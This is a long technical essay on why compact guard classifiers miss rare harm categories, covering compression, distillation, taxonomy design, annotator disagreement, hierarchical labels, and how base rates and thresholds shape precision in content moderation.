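A network with fewer parameters can represent fewer distinctions. Training on average loss favors the distinctions that apply to more messages, because a feature that helps classify 2% of messages lowers the loss ten times as much as an equally effective feature that helps classify 0.2%.

Pruning can apply the same preference directly. When Fedorov and colleagues narrowed their guard model's layers from 8,192 hidden neurons to 6,400, they kept the neurons with the highest mean squared activation over the training data. Suppose one neuron activates at 1 on every message, and another activates at 10 on the 0.1% of messages that concern a rare harm and at 0 on the rest. Their mean squared activations are 1 and 0.1, so this rule removes the specialized neuron first. Real neurons are seldom so specialized, and Fedorov and colleagues also trained the model further after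 pruning, which can restore some of what it lost.

The most careful measurements are on images. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks for every setting to separate the effects of compression from random variation between training runs. Their pruning method sets the smallest weights to zero during training, and their quantization methods store the weights of a trained network with fewer bits. For each ImageNet class, they tested whether compression changed accuracy by significantly more or less than it changed the network's overall accuracy.

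| Compression of a ResNet-50 | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 |

Here too, chance alone would produce about 50 affected classes, so 30% pruning and 16-bit weights had little effect. Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one point but shifted 170 classes. Some classes improved and others got worse, and the average loss was far larger than the average gain. Eight-bit quantization had much less effect than heavy pruning.

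Hooker and colleagues also looked for the individual images behind these shifts, where the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of ImageNet's test images. The unpruned network classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. The study's most direct evidence about rarity comes from a collection of celebrity faces, in which uncommon attributes were overrepresented among the affected images.

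But many of the images were hard for reasons unrelated to rarity. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. The participants judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They found that 44% of the affected images required choosing between closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the apparent damage from compression is therefore a problem with the labels or categories that was partly hidden when the network was larger.

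### What quantization shifts

Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it. In the 4-bit scheme of Fedorov and colleagues, up to 256 weights share a scale, and each weight becomes that scale times a whole number from −8 to 7. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.033 becomes 0.04 and a weight of 0.009 becomes 0. Across the network, these rounding errors together slightly change the raw number behind each score.

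That change matters more when the score is close to the threshold. If rounding lowers the raw number by 0.3, a score of 0.55 falls to 0.48 and the classifier no longer flags the message, while a score of 0.95 falls only to 0.93. Harmful messages from a category with few training examples are more likely to have middling scores, so rounding could cause the classifier to miss more of them.

Experiments support the first half of this argument, that uncertain predictions change most. *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, as weights in image classifiers went from 8 bits to 4, low-confidence predictions changed first. These were also the least accurate predictions, so the changes lowered overall accuracy only slightly.

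Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, found a similar pattern in language models answering multiple-choice questions. On one benchmark, 4-bit quantization lowered the average confidence in the true answer from 56.8% to 53.7% for LLaMA-7B and from 61.1% to 59.7% for Mistral-7B. In most model families, quantization changed smaller models more. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports mostly minor changes in average confidence, with exceptions such as a 6% drop for Qwen-7B on sentiment analysis.

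Compression can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) quantized Qwen3-0.6B, a language model about the size of a cheap classifier, and tested it on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy got 49.5% right and a 6-bit copy got 49.8%, but the two copies disagreed on 15.8% of the questions. At 4 bits, accuracy fell to 36.8%. Khan and T used plain rounding, which is harsher than Fedorov and colleagues' method of training their guard with the rounding in place so that the weights could adapt.

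None of these experiments tested rare categories, so the second half of the argument remains a conjecture. If it is right, the damage should be fairly easy to repair. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers successfully recalibrated models after quantizing them, which suggests that the distortion is systematic. If so, an operator could recover many of the lost messages by lowering the threshold.

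### Distillation methods for rare classes

Lowering the threshold helps much less when the student has learned to score a kind of harmful message as confidently safe. Developers can look for inherited errors by running the teacher on the harmful messages the student misses. If the teacher misses them too, a larger student trained on the same labels would probably repeat the mistake. If the teacher catches them, the cause is more likely to be lost capacity or rounding, and developers can tell which by testing a copy of the student at full precision.

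To limit inherited errors, Lukasik and colleagues gave each class its own weight on the teacher. Their method, AdaAlpha, sets

$$\alpha_y=\max\bigl(0,\ \text{average of } p_y-\bar p_{\text{other}}\bigr),$$

where the average is over held-out examples of class $y$, and $\bar p_{\text{other}}$ is the teacher's mean probability for the other classes. In the self-harm example, $p_y$ is 0.10 and $\bar p_{\text{other}}$ is 0.45. If that message were typical of its class, $\alpha_y$ would be 0 and the student would learn self-harm from the true labels alone.

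On CIFAR-100-LT, AdaAlpha raised average accuracy from 45.4% with plain distillation to 48.6%, and accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0.9% to 4.2%. On ImageNet-LT, it did not improve accuracy on the 100 worst classes, which was 1.4% without distillation and 1.1% with either plain distillation or AdaAlpha. AdaAlpha also needs true labels for the rare classes, both to evaluate the teacher and to replace it, which guard developers tend to lack.

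Wang and colleagues changed the training objective to minimize the highest average loss of any class. After each round, the algorithm measures the loss on every class in a validation set and increases the weight of classes with high loss. They tried the worst-class, balanced and ordinary objectives for both teacher and student. The table shows selected results for teachers and students of the same size, as percentage accuracy on the worst class followed by the average over classes.

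| Teacher's objective | Student's objective | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Ordinary | 57.3 / 76.3 | 0.0 / 43.3 |
| No teacher | Worst-class | 74.8 / 80.3 | 10.3 / 44.3 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 36.7 / 69.5 | 0.0 / 43.9 |
| Ordinary | Balanced | 71.2 / 80.5 | 4.4 / 50.4 |
| Balanced | Worst-class | 75.6 / 80.8 | 12.5 / 34.1 |
| Worst-class | Worst-class | 74.7 / 78.0 | 13.2 / 31.9 |

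With ten classes, the worst-class objective reduced average accuracy by almost nothing. With 100 classes, it raised worst-class accuracy from 4.4% to 13.2% but lowered average accuracy by 18.5 points, a loss few operators would accept. Most of the gain also appears without a teacher, so it comes more from the objective than from better distillation.

A teacher's accuracy on its worst class poorly predicted how well its student would do. Wang and colleagues explain that the student needs a teacher whose probabilities, after division by class frequency, are close to the true ones, and such a teacher can still often choose the wrong class. They also distilled ResNet-56 teachers into smaller ResNet-32 students, some of which had better combinations of worst-class and average accuracy than the teachers, so a smaller network needn't be worse on rare classes.

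Kim instead corrected the teacher's bias toward common classes. The method divides the classes into common, medium and rare groups and splits the distillation loss into two parts. One part compares how much probability the teacher and student give to each group. The other compares how they divide that probability among the classes within a group. Ordinary distillation multiplies this second part by the teacher's probability for the group. If the teacher gives the rare group 10%, the student's mistakes in telling rare classes apart count a tenth as much as they would without that multiplication. Kim's method rescales the teacher's group probabilities so that each group has the same total in every batch, and gives the comparisons within groups equal weight.

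On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance of 100 to 1, this raised one small student's accuracy on the rarest third of classes to 27.2%. The teacher reached 15.3% and the best competing distillation method 15.1%. Overall accuracy also rose, from 46.1% with the best competitor to 51.1%. The gains on rare classes in ImageNet-LT were smaller, between 1.1 and 3.2 points. The competing methods assume balanced classes, so any correction for class frequency, such as logit adjustment, would probably have achieved some of the improvement.

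### Tests on text classifiers

These remedies were all tested on images, and Hooker and colleagues left language, among other areas, for later work. In the closest test on harmful text, however, compression slightly raised accuracy. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou distilled BERT into the smaller DistilBERT to separate toxic posts from harmless ones in HateXplain, a set of social media posts. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to between 73.6% and 74.6%, depending on the distillation temperature.

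Distillation also made the student's errors more even across the groups that the posts targeted. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou measured the gaps between groups in recall and in false-positive rate, and used the larger of the two. At a temperature of 9, distillation reduced this gap from 4.8 points to 1.3 for gender and from 6.4 to 3.0 for race. The teacher's own gaps were small, so the student had a good model to copy. But these are broad groups within a single toxic category, and the result is weak evidence about a rare category such as hateful threats.

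Distillation can also add information about rare cases. *Towards Better Query Classification with Multi-Expert Knowledge Condensation in JD Ads Search* (2023) describes a small classifier that sorts shopping queries. Many rare queries have no reliable category label, so giving them more weight often doesn't help. Instead, the system uses large BERT models to predict their categories and trains the small classifier on those predictions. A guard model could benefit too, if its teacher classifies the rare category well.

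The published comparison for guard models is coarser, with no scores by harm category. In English, the compressed guard of Fedorov and colleagues scored an F1 of 0.904, against 0.899 for an uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same generation and 0.939 for the 8-billion-parameter teacher. Compared with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the compressed guard scored higher in Portuguese (0.844 against 0.798) but lower in French (0.873 against 0.939), where its false-positive rate was 7.2% rather than 1.2%. A drop as large as the one in French could have gone unnoticed in a rare harm category.

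## The explanation from badly drawn categories, and what hierarchies change

In tests by Cruz Filho and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-million-parameter network both had an F1 of about 0.20 on harmful advice. If compression had caused the small model to miss this category, the teacher should have done better. The researchers concluded that the problem was the definition of the category.

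### Why "harmful advice" is hard to separate

Cruz Filho and colleagues based their taxonomy on a public standard that includes a hazard called specialized advice, which covers harmful medical, legal or financial guidance. They widened that category to include other harms delivered through advice. A request for tips on hiding income from the tax office then fits both harmful advice and "illicit acts", because it asks for advice on committing a crime. A question about doubling a dose of medicine reads like any other health question unless the reader knows that the dose is dangerous. The models mostly labeled harmful advice as "safe" or "illicit acts".

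The labels made the overlap between categories a bigger problem. Only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe labels in the main training set include two categories, and none in the test set do. A request that fits both the advice and crime categories therefore has only one accepted label, and a model that predicts the other gets no credit.

Cruz Filho and colleagues describe advice as a modifier of an act, which shouldn't be a category alongside the act itself. Other taxonomies mix levels in the same way. *AgentDoG* (2026) notes that taxonomies often list prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads) alongside unauthorized access, although the first is a source of risk and the second is something the agent does. *KSAFE-MM* (2026) criticizes an earlier benchmark for having separate categories for economic harm and fraud, since both cover financial damage.

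One remedy, proposed by Cruz Filho and colleagues, is to limit the harmful advice category to the standard's original hazard and put advice on committing an act in the category for that act. Another is to label each aspect of a risk separately. AgentDoG and *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, record where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm resulted.

The failure at every size is limited evidence that the category's boundary is unclear, because all the small models learned from one teacher's labels and the only other large model in the comparison belongs to the same family as the teacher. The teacher also used its own list of hazards, which Cruz Filho and colleagues translated into their seven categories. Only its code for specialized advice translated into harmful advice, so the small models had almost no labels for the wider definition. They may have failed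 because they weren't taught that definition, which relabeling could fix. The test labels are also translations from other benchmarks' categories, and the team didn't measure how well they match human judgment.

### Vague definitions and inconsistent labels

When people can't agree on a boundary, no classifier can score well on it. Suppose a test set contains 100 clear cases of harmful advice and 200 borderline ones, and annotators mark a random half of the borderline cases as harmful. A model that flags all 300 has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80. If it flags only the clear cases, its F1 is 0.67. A larger model won't beat 0.80 on average, because nothing in the text predicts which borderline cases the annotators marked.

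Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions make annotators rely on their own judgment, and that the resulting inconsistent labels interfere with the model's training. To prevent this, the researchers made the categories as mutually exclusive as they could and held regular sessions on disputed cases. They looked for remaining errors by splitting the training data in half, training a model on each half and using each model to score the other half. They then audited some of the examples where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabeled the whole disputed group.

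The size of the problem depends on the category. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, under six definitions of each category. The shortest definitions were a sentence or two from published taxonomies, and the longest were structured documents with rulings on edge cases, including one for harassment that runs to over 300 lines. For hate speech, the labels from any two definitions differed on 0.3% to 2% of conversations. For non-violent crime, which ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, they differed on 20.9% to 58.7%.

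Berlin and Swanda also gave the longest definitions to three people and three language models. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 did not get a unanimous label for harmful intent.

| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |

Even with the full definition, people disagreed on 30% of the conversations about non-violent crime. Some annotators filed a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, and didn't also mark it as non-violent crime. Others reacted to surface features, such as a death threat with no identifiable target. Disagreement about hate speech may have been low partly because there was little of it to label, since HarmBench has no hate-speech category and annotators easily agree that something is absent.

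Annotators also often disagree about prompts that a guard has misclassified. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected such prompts and reports a kappa of 0.55 between annotators deciding which were harmful. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.56 for three guard models and one accuracy-based measure applied to the same answers. Each guard was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others. ShieldGemma, for instance, flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others did, but more about chemical and radiological weapons.

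Better definitions can remove only some of this disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes. Annotators sometimes make mistakes, such as judging the prompt instead of the answer. Sometimes the policy has no rule for the case, such as a harmful request framed as a hypothetical. Annotators may also hold different values, for instance about whether information on sexual behavior is harmful. Adding rules to the policy can fill the gaps, but it can settle a conflict of values only by favoring one view over another.

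### Training on one taxonomy and testing on another

A guard can apply its own categories consistently and still score badly on data labeled with someone else's. Markov and colleagues compared their model with Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-moderation service, on two test sets, one labeled under OpenAI's taxonomy and one from Jigsaw. The table shows AUPRC for some of the categories.

| Source of labels | Category | Perspective | OpenAI |
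|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI | Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| Jigsaw | Toxic | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Jigsaw | Threat | 0.749 | 0.614 |
| Jigsaw | Insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Jigsaw | Identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |

Each system did better on data labeled under its own scheme, except that OpenAI's model did slightly better on Jigsaw's identity hate category. OpenAI's model did worse on the other Jigsaw categories even though its training set included half of Jigsaw's training data. Some of the gap may come from differences in the texts, and OpenAI's categories only approximately matched Jigsaw's "toxic" and "threat". Hate detection transferred best between the labeling schemes. OpenAI's model also beat Perspective at detecting hate in two outside datasets, which fits Berlin and Swanda's finding that definitions of hate speech differ little.

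More recent guards show similar gaps. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, mapped many datasets into one scheme with 106 categories and used it to train a 12-billion-parameter guard. On prompts, the guard's macro-F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3. These scores mainly reflect the safe-or-unsafe decision, and the new guard had trained on data from the same collection, which could explain much of its lead.

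Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, tested how often guards name the right category for unsafe text. Their 7-billion-parameter model was right 77% of the time under its own taxonomy but 49% under that of Aegis 2.0, another safety dataset. Its accuracy under OpenAI's taxonomy was also 77%, so changing the taxonomy doesn't always lower accuracy. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 23%, 25% and 60% under the same three taxonomies, in that order.

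Developers who pool datasets bring these mismatches into their training data. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines nine safety datasets and warns that directly translating their labels adds noise. Its team had three models relabel every example under a shared list of 15 categories. The team kept a label if all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories, and sent the other examples to human annotators.

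### Broad classes and severe subclasses

A hierarchical taxonomy places severe categories inside broader ones, such as hateful threats inside hate. A classifier can follow this structure by detecting the broad class (the parent) first and then looking for the severe subclass within it:

$$P(\text{subclass})=P(\text{parent})\times P(\text{subclass}\mid\text{parent}).$$

If a message has an 80% chance of being hateful, and a hateful message like it has a 70% chance of being a threat, the message has a 56% chance of being a hateful threat.

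A hierarchy can make a rare category easier to learn. In Markov and colleagues' random sample, hateful threats make up about one in 3,300 of all messages but very roughly one in six hateful messages, so they are much less rare for a second classifier that receives only hate. The parent category's examples also help with the subclass, because they train the first classifier to recognize slurs and attacks on groups.

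A parent class also helps when the classifier splits its probability among several subclasses. Suppose it gives a message a 30% chance of being about fraud, 30% cybercrime and 25% drug offenses, with no overlap between the three. A flat classifier with a threshold of 0.5 wouldn't flag the message, but the chance that it belongs to the parent class, crime, is 85%. A parent class wouldn't help much with harmful advice, because models often confuse it with harmless text.

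Markov and colleagues found that subclasses also largely reduced disagreement among annotators, perhaps because an annotator can mark a case as mild without deciding whether it belongs in the category at all. In *Paved with True Intents*, annotators who disagreed on a four-point scale of harm usually chose neighboring points. But the kappa of 0.55 is for the scale reduced to two levels, so annotators still disagreed about where harm begins.

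The drawback is that each stage adds its own misses. If the first stage catches 85% of hateful threats and the second recognizes 80% of those, the system catches only 68%. A threat phrased politely enough to get past the first stage never reaches the classifier that might have recognized it. Lowering the first stage's threshold helps, but it gives the second stage more work and more false alarms. Markov and colleagues avoided the problem by using the hierarchy only for labels. Their model computes all eight scores separately, so it can flag a hateful threat even if the score for hate is low.

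Recent comparisons don't isolate what a hierarchy contributes to a guard model. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and Sun, 2026) compared three separate BERT encoders used in sequence with one shared encoder that has three outputs, on tweets labeled in three steps: whether the tweet is offensive, whether it has a target, and whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. The separate encoders did better at every step. Their largest gain, 7.1 points of macro-F1, was on the second step, where targeted tweets outnumber untargeted ones by 7.5 to 1.

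Both designs use the same hierarchy, however, and the sequence has three times as many parameters. The scores for the second and third steps come from tweets that truly belong at those steps, so they don't account for tweets the first filter would have dropped. When Ren and colleagues ran the whole sequence on its own predictions, about a fifth of the errors came from the first filter, and the later steps couldn't correct them.

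*Sound Effects Dataset Unification With the Universal Category System* (2026) directly compares flat and two-stage classifiers for sound recognition. It reports that the flat classifier beat the two-stage one by 5, 7 and 10 points on three datasets and performed about equally well on a fourth. Given the correct parent class, the two-stage classifier beat the flat one by 20 to 25 points on the first three. Knowing the parent made the subclass much easier to identify, but first-stage errors more than canceled that gain.

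Zaratiana and colleagues tested a small encoder that computes a safe-or-unsafe verdict and a set of harm categories at the same time, and let any detected category change a "safe" verdict to "unsafe". This raised average F1 on prompts from 87.0 to 87.7. F1 rose by 4.3 and 3.2 points on two tests dominated by clearly harmful prompts, but fell by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation data, where the override caused more false alarms. Average F1 on answers didn't change. The override can correct a "safe" verdict on harmful text, but it doesn't make the subclasses easier to learn.

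Finer labels may also help without a hierarchical classifier. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of posts that combine text and images, found that open models trained on a broad "hateful" label missed many harmful posts but raised few false alarms. Training and testing them on finer labels for intolerance brought the two error rates closer together. Because the test labels changed along with the training labels, the improvement may come partly from an easier task.

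### What merging hides

Developers with too few examples often merge categories, as Cruz Filho and colleagues did when they put child sexual exploitation under sexual content and weapons of mass destruction under physical harm. They also merged hazards that share detectable features, which can help with blocking because a request for sexual material about a child may contain much of the vocabulary that the classifier learned from adult material.

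But a good score on the merged class doesn't show how well a classifier detects the rare one. In a hypothetical test set with 980 prompts about adult sexual content and 20 about child exploitation, a classifier that catches 95% of the first group and none of the second would have an overall recall of 93%, one of the best results in the table.

Merging categories also prevents operators from setting a separate threshold for each harm. A platform that allows erotic fiction but needs to block child exploitation can't do both with a single "sexual content" score, because raising the threshold to let the fiction through also lets through more of the exploitation material. An operator who wants a lower threshold for biological weapons than for bar fights has the same problem if one score covers both.

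Developers can merge categories in training and still test them separately. The standard's test prompts have the original hazard labels, so Cruz Filho and colleagues could have counted how many child-exploitation prompts their sexual-content output caught. Instead, they published scores for the seven merged categories. Counting the child-exploitation prompts would show whether the merged category covers the rare harm, although it wouldn't give operators a separate control for it.

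Developers who generate their training data have a reason to divide categories further. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard trained on generated examples, argues that a broad instruction to the generator yields only a few typical cases, while detailed subcategories make it cover more of each harm. Scoring each subcategory separately then shows where the guard fails.

### Policies supplied at run time

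*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a guard with fixed categories needs new labels or retraining whenever a definition changes. Some newer models instead read a written policy along with each message. An operator could then fix the "harmful advice" category with two sentences in the policy. One would limit the category to medical, legal and financial guidance, and the other would assign advice on committing an act to the category for that act.

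OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open models of this kind, with roughly 120 and 20 billion parameters. In an internal test, each text came with several policies, and the model got credit only if it applied all of them correctly. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the general-purpose models they were built from. This measure is strict enough that a model with a 90% chance of applying each of seven policies correctly, independently of the others, would score 48%.

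OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better than these models, and that the models are hard to run on all of a platform's content because of the time and computing power they need.

Smaller models may be unable to follow a long policy. Berlin and Swanda had six language models label 1,200 conversations per category from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with the long one. With the short definition, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the long definition, the most capable models disagreed on fewer than 3, in one case a 57-fold reduction. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of its family, the rate stayed about ten times higher. They attribute this to the difficulty of carrying out the policy's decision logic. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter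 safeguard model, which was trained to apply policies, mostly kept up with the larger ones, but it is at least 20 times the size of a cheap classifier.

Compact guards offer some of this flexibility. Zaratiana and colleagues' encoder lets operators choose among supported categories, but the team left broader tests on other taxonomies for later. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small guard that accepts a free-text policy. It has a fast mode for filtering traffic and a slower one that reasons through the policy before giving a verdict. *SafePyramid* (2026) is a benchmark for guards of this kind. Its policies use fictional concepts, so a model can't succeed by relying on a taxonomy it learned in training.

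A developer can also give the long policy only to the large model that labels training data for a small, cheap classifier. Berlin and Swanda intend their method partly for this purpose, but their experiments measured agreement between labels and didn't train a classifier on them. Consistent labels would remove one cause of failure, but the classifier would still have to learn a complicated boundary from examples.

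### Harms that fit no category

Even a carefully written taxonomy omits harms that its authors didn't foresee. Yu and colleagues trained ProGuard, which handles images as well as text, to detect such gaps. During training, they removed random categories from the list in the prompt. When the right category was missing, they rewarded the model for detecting that none of the others fit and for proposing a name close in meaning to the missing one.

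The researchers then tested ProGuard on seven datasets with half the categories removed. The 7-billion-parameter version recognized missing categories with an F1 between 57% and 68%, compared with 15% to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tended to force harms into the remaining categories. Naming the missing category was much harder, and ProGuard's answers averaged between 6 and 33 on a scale from 0 to 100 for closeness in meaning.

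The test is easier than detecting a truly new harm, because the removed categories were familiar harms, such as fraud or self-harm, that probably appeared in the underlying model's earlier training data. ProGuard proposes a category only after it classifies the content as unsafe, so it misses a new harm that looks harmless, as any hierarchy would.

*BraveGuard* (2026) extends the taxonomy before training guards. An AI agent searches papers and reports for threats to agents that operate computers, adds new risk categories and attack patterns to a list, and uses what it finds to choose its next search terms. The system turns these threats into tasks, records how an agent handles them, and trains guards on the labeled recordings. This provides training examples for a new category before it becomes common in traffic, but only if someone has already written about the threat.

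## The explanation from base rates and thresholds

More examples, a larger network and a clearer policy can each make a classifier better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones, but none of them makes harmful messages more common. If self-harm makes up 0.04% of prompts, as Markov and colleagues estimated, there are about 2,500 other prompts for each one about self-harm. Even a low false-positive rate can therefore produce more false alarms than correct detections, and an operator who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms misses more of the harmful prompts.

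### From error rates to precision

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence of a category, $R$ the classifier's recall and $F$ its false-positive rate. Out of $N$ messages, $\pi N$ are harmful, and the classifier flags $R\pi N$ of those. It also flags $F(1-\pi)N$ harmless ones. Precision is therefore

$$P=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

If 400 of a million prompts are about self-harm, a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate correctly flags 320 of them and wrongly flags 9,996 other prompts, so its precision is about 3%. The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to other categories, using prevalence figures from Markov and colleagues, and to an imagined crisis-support app where 5% of messages are about self-harm.

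| Setting | Harmful per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful threats | 170 | 136 | 9,998 | 1.3% |
| Self-harm | 400 | 320 | 9,996 | 3.1% |
| Sexual content | 14,900 | 11,920 | 9,851 | 54.8% |
| Self-harm, crisis-support app | 50,000 | 40,000 | 9,500 | 80.8% |

Writing the formula in terms of odds makes the dependence on prevalence clearer:

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{R}{F}.$$

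Here $R/F$ is 80, so a flag raises the odds of self-harm from 1 to 2,499 to about 1 to 31. The flag is very informative, but the message is still probably harmless. At 80% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.03% for half the flags to be correct, and about 0.0036% for nine in ten to be correct.

Better recall hardly improves precision. A classifier that caught all 400 self-harm prompts at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of 3.8%. Precision would reach 24% if the classifier kept its recall of 80% but produced a tenth as many false positives.

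Base rates explain why a classifier with good test results can miss much of the harm once an operator has adjusted its threshold for real traffic. They can't explain low recall on a test set at a fixed threshold, because neither recall nor the false-positive rate depends on prevalence.

### What a higher threshold costs

How much recall falls depends on how far apart the scores of harmful and harmless messages are. Suppose the raw scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give 80% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Moving the threshold then has the following effects on the million prompts.

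| False-positive rate | Recall | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 377 | 56,600 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 80% | 320 | 9,996 | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 212 | 1,000 | 17.5% |
| 0.03% | 40% | 158 | 300 | 34.5% |
| 0.012% | 31% | 123 | 120 | 50.6% |

If an operator requires half the flags to be correct, the classifier misses more than two thirds of the self-harm prompts. Yet it is a good classifier by ordinary standards, since it would be 94% accurate at the threshold in the top row on a test set where half the prompts are harmful.

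The same model shows why the problem can be worse for cheap classifiers, although the arithmetic applies to classifiers of any size. If the two curves were one standard deviation further apart, accuracy on the balanced test would rise from 94% to 98%, and recall in live traffic at 50% precision would rise from 31% to 77%. Two classifiers that differ by four points on a balanced benchmark can therefore differ by 46 points in the share of harm they catch. These figures are only illustrative, because real scores don't follow neat bell curves and the result depends heavily on the few harmless messages with the highest scores.

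### Setting a threshold for each category

Low precision isn't always a failure. If a missed message costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, the operator should flag a message when its probability of harm $p$ satisfies

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}.$$

How bad a false positive is compared with a miss depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose an operator considers one missed self-harm prompt as bad as 200 needless helpline banners. The cut-off is then about 0.5%, and the best row in the table above is the one with a false-positive rate of 1%, which has a recall of 80% despite its precision of 3%. If a flag instead suspends the account, and the operator considers a miss only as bad as four wrongful suspensions, the cut-off is 20% and the best row is the last, where the same classifier has a recall of 31%.

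Some operators respond in steps of increasing severity. When ChatGPT detects an attempt to find child abuse material, OpenAI now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. Each step could have its own threshold, since wrongly reporting someone does much more damage than showing a needless warning.

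Repeated use makes false alarms more noticeable. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. A guard that checks 13 categories, each with that rate and independent errors, would flag about 12% of harmless messages.

False alarms about self-harm also have consequences that are hard to quantify. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) points out that overly aggressive detection can put vulnerable young people under surveillance when they are looking for support, while overly cautious detection misses real crises.

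Where people check the flags, their time may limit the choice of threshold more than the relative harm of misses and false alarms does. At one minute per flag, the 10,316 flags in the example take 172 hours to review. A service with 100 million prompts a day would need more than 2,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts for self-harm alone. If its reviewers can handle only 500 flags per million prompts, the threshold has to be close to the one in the fourth row of the table, where recall is 40%, however bad a miss is.

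Categories also share a limited pool of reviewers, whose time is best spent on the messages with the highest probability of harm multiplied by severity. By this measure, a message with a 1% chance of belonging to a very severe category should get the same priority as one with a 50% chance of belonging to a category a fiftieth as severe. Setting the same minimum precision for every category instead forces the highest thresholds on the rarest categories, however severe they are.

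Developers who use someone else's classifier often have little information to guide how they use it. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to its free moderation service, leaves developers to decide under their own policies whether to filter content, send it for review or act on accounts. The service returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category. But OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet for the model reports only AUPRC on public test data, and does not give thresholds or precision in live traffic.

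In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asked whether to have zero tolerance for sexual content about minors but more tolerance for other sexual or violent content, and how to choose the thresholds. A reply said that the service doesn't return the thresholds it uses for its own flags, so developers have to guess them. François and colleagues warn that without performance data, teams set thresholds badly and assign reviewers to the wrong work, and that some lose confidence in a tool and abandon it.

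### Why balanced test data mislead

Many developers tune thresholds on test sets in which a large share of the messages is harmful. Even if the scores are well calibrated on such a test set, they are not in live traffic, where harmful messages are much rarer. On a test set that is half harmful, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the message is harmful. If the prevalence in live traffic is 0.04%, the odds there are lower by a factor of 2,499, so the same score means a probability of 3.8%. A message needs a score of 0.9996 to have a 50% probability of being harmful. Class weights in training shift the odds in the same way, but in the opposite direction.

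This correction assumes that harmful and harmless messages look the same in the test set as in real use. Markov and colleagues found that their production prompts were usually much longer than the texts in public datasets and often contained worked examples for the model to follow. Their testers also found that the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. If a quirk like this affected 0.5% of harmless prompts, it would cause 5,000 false alarms per million, far more than the 400 prompts about self-harm. A test set with few such prompts might not reveal the problem.

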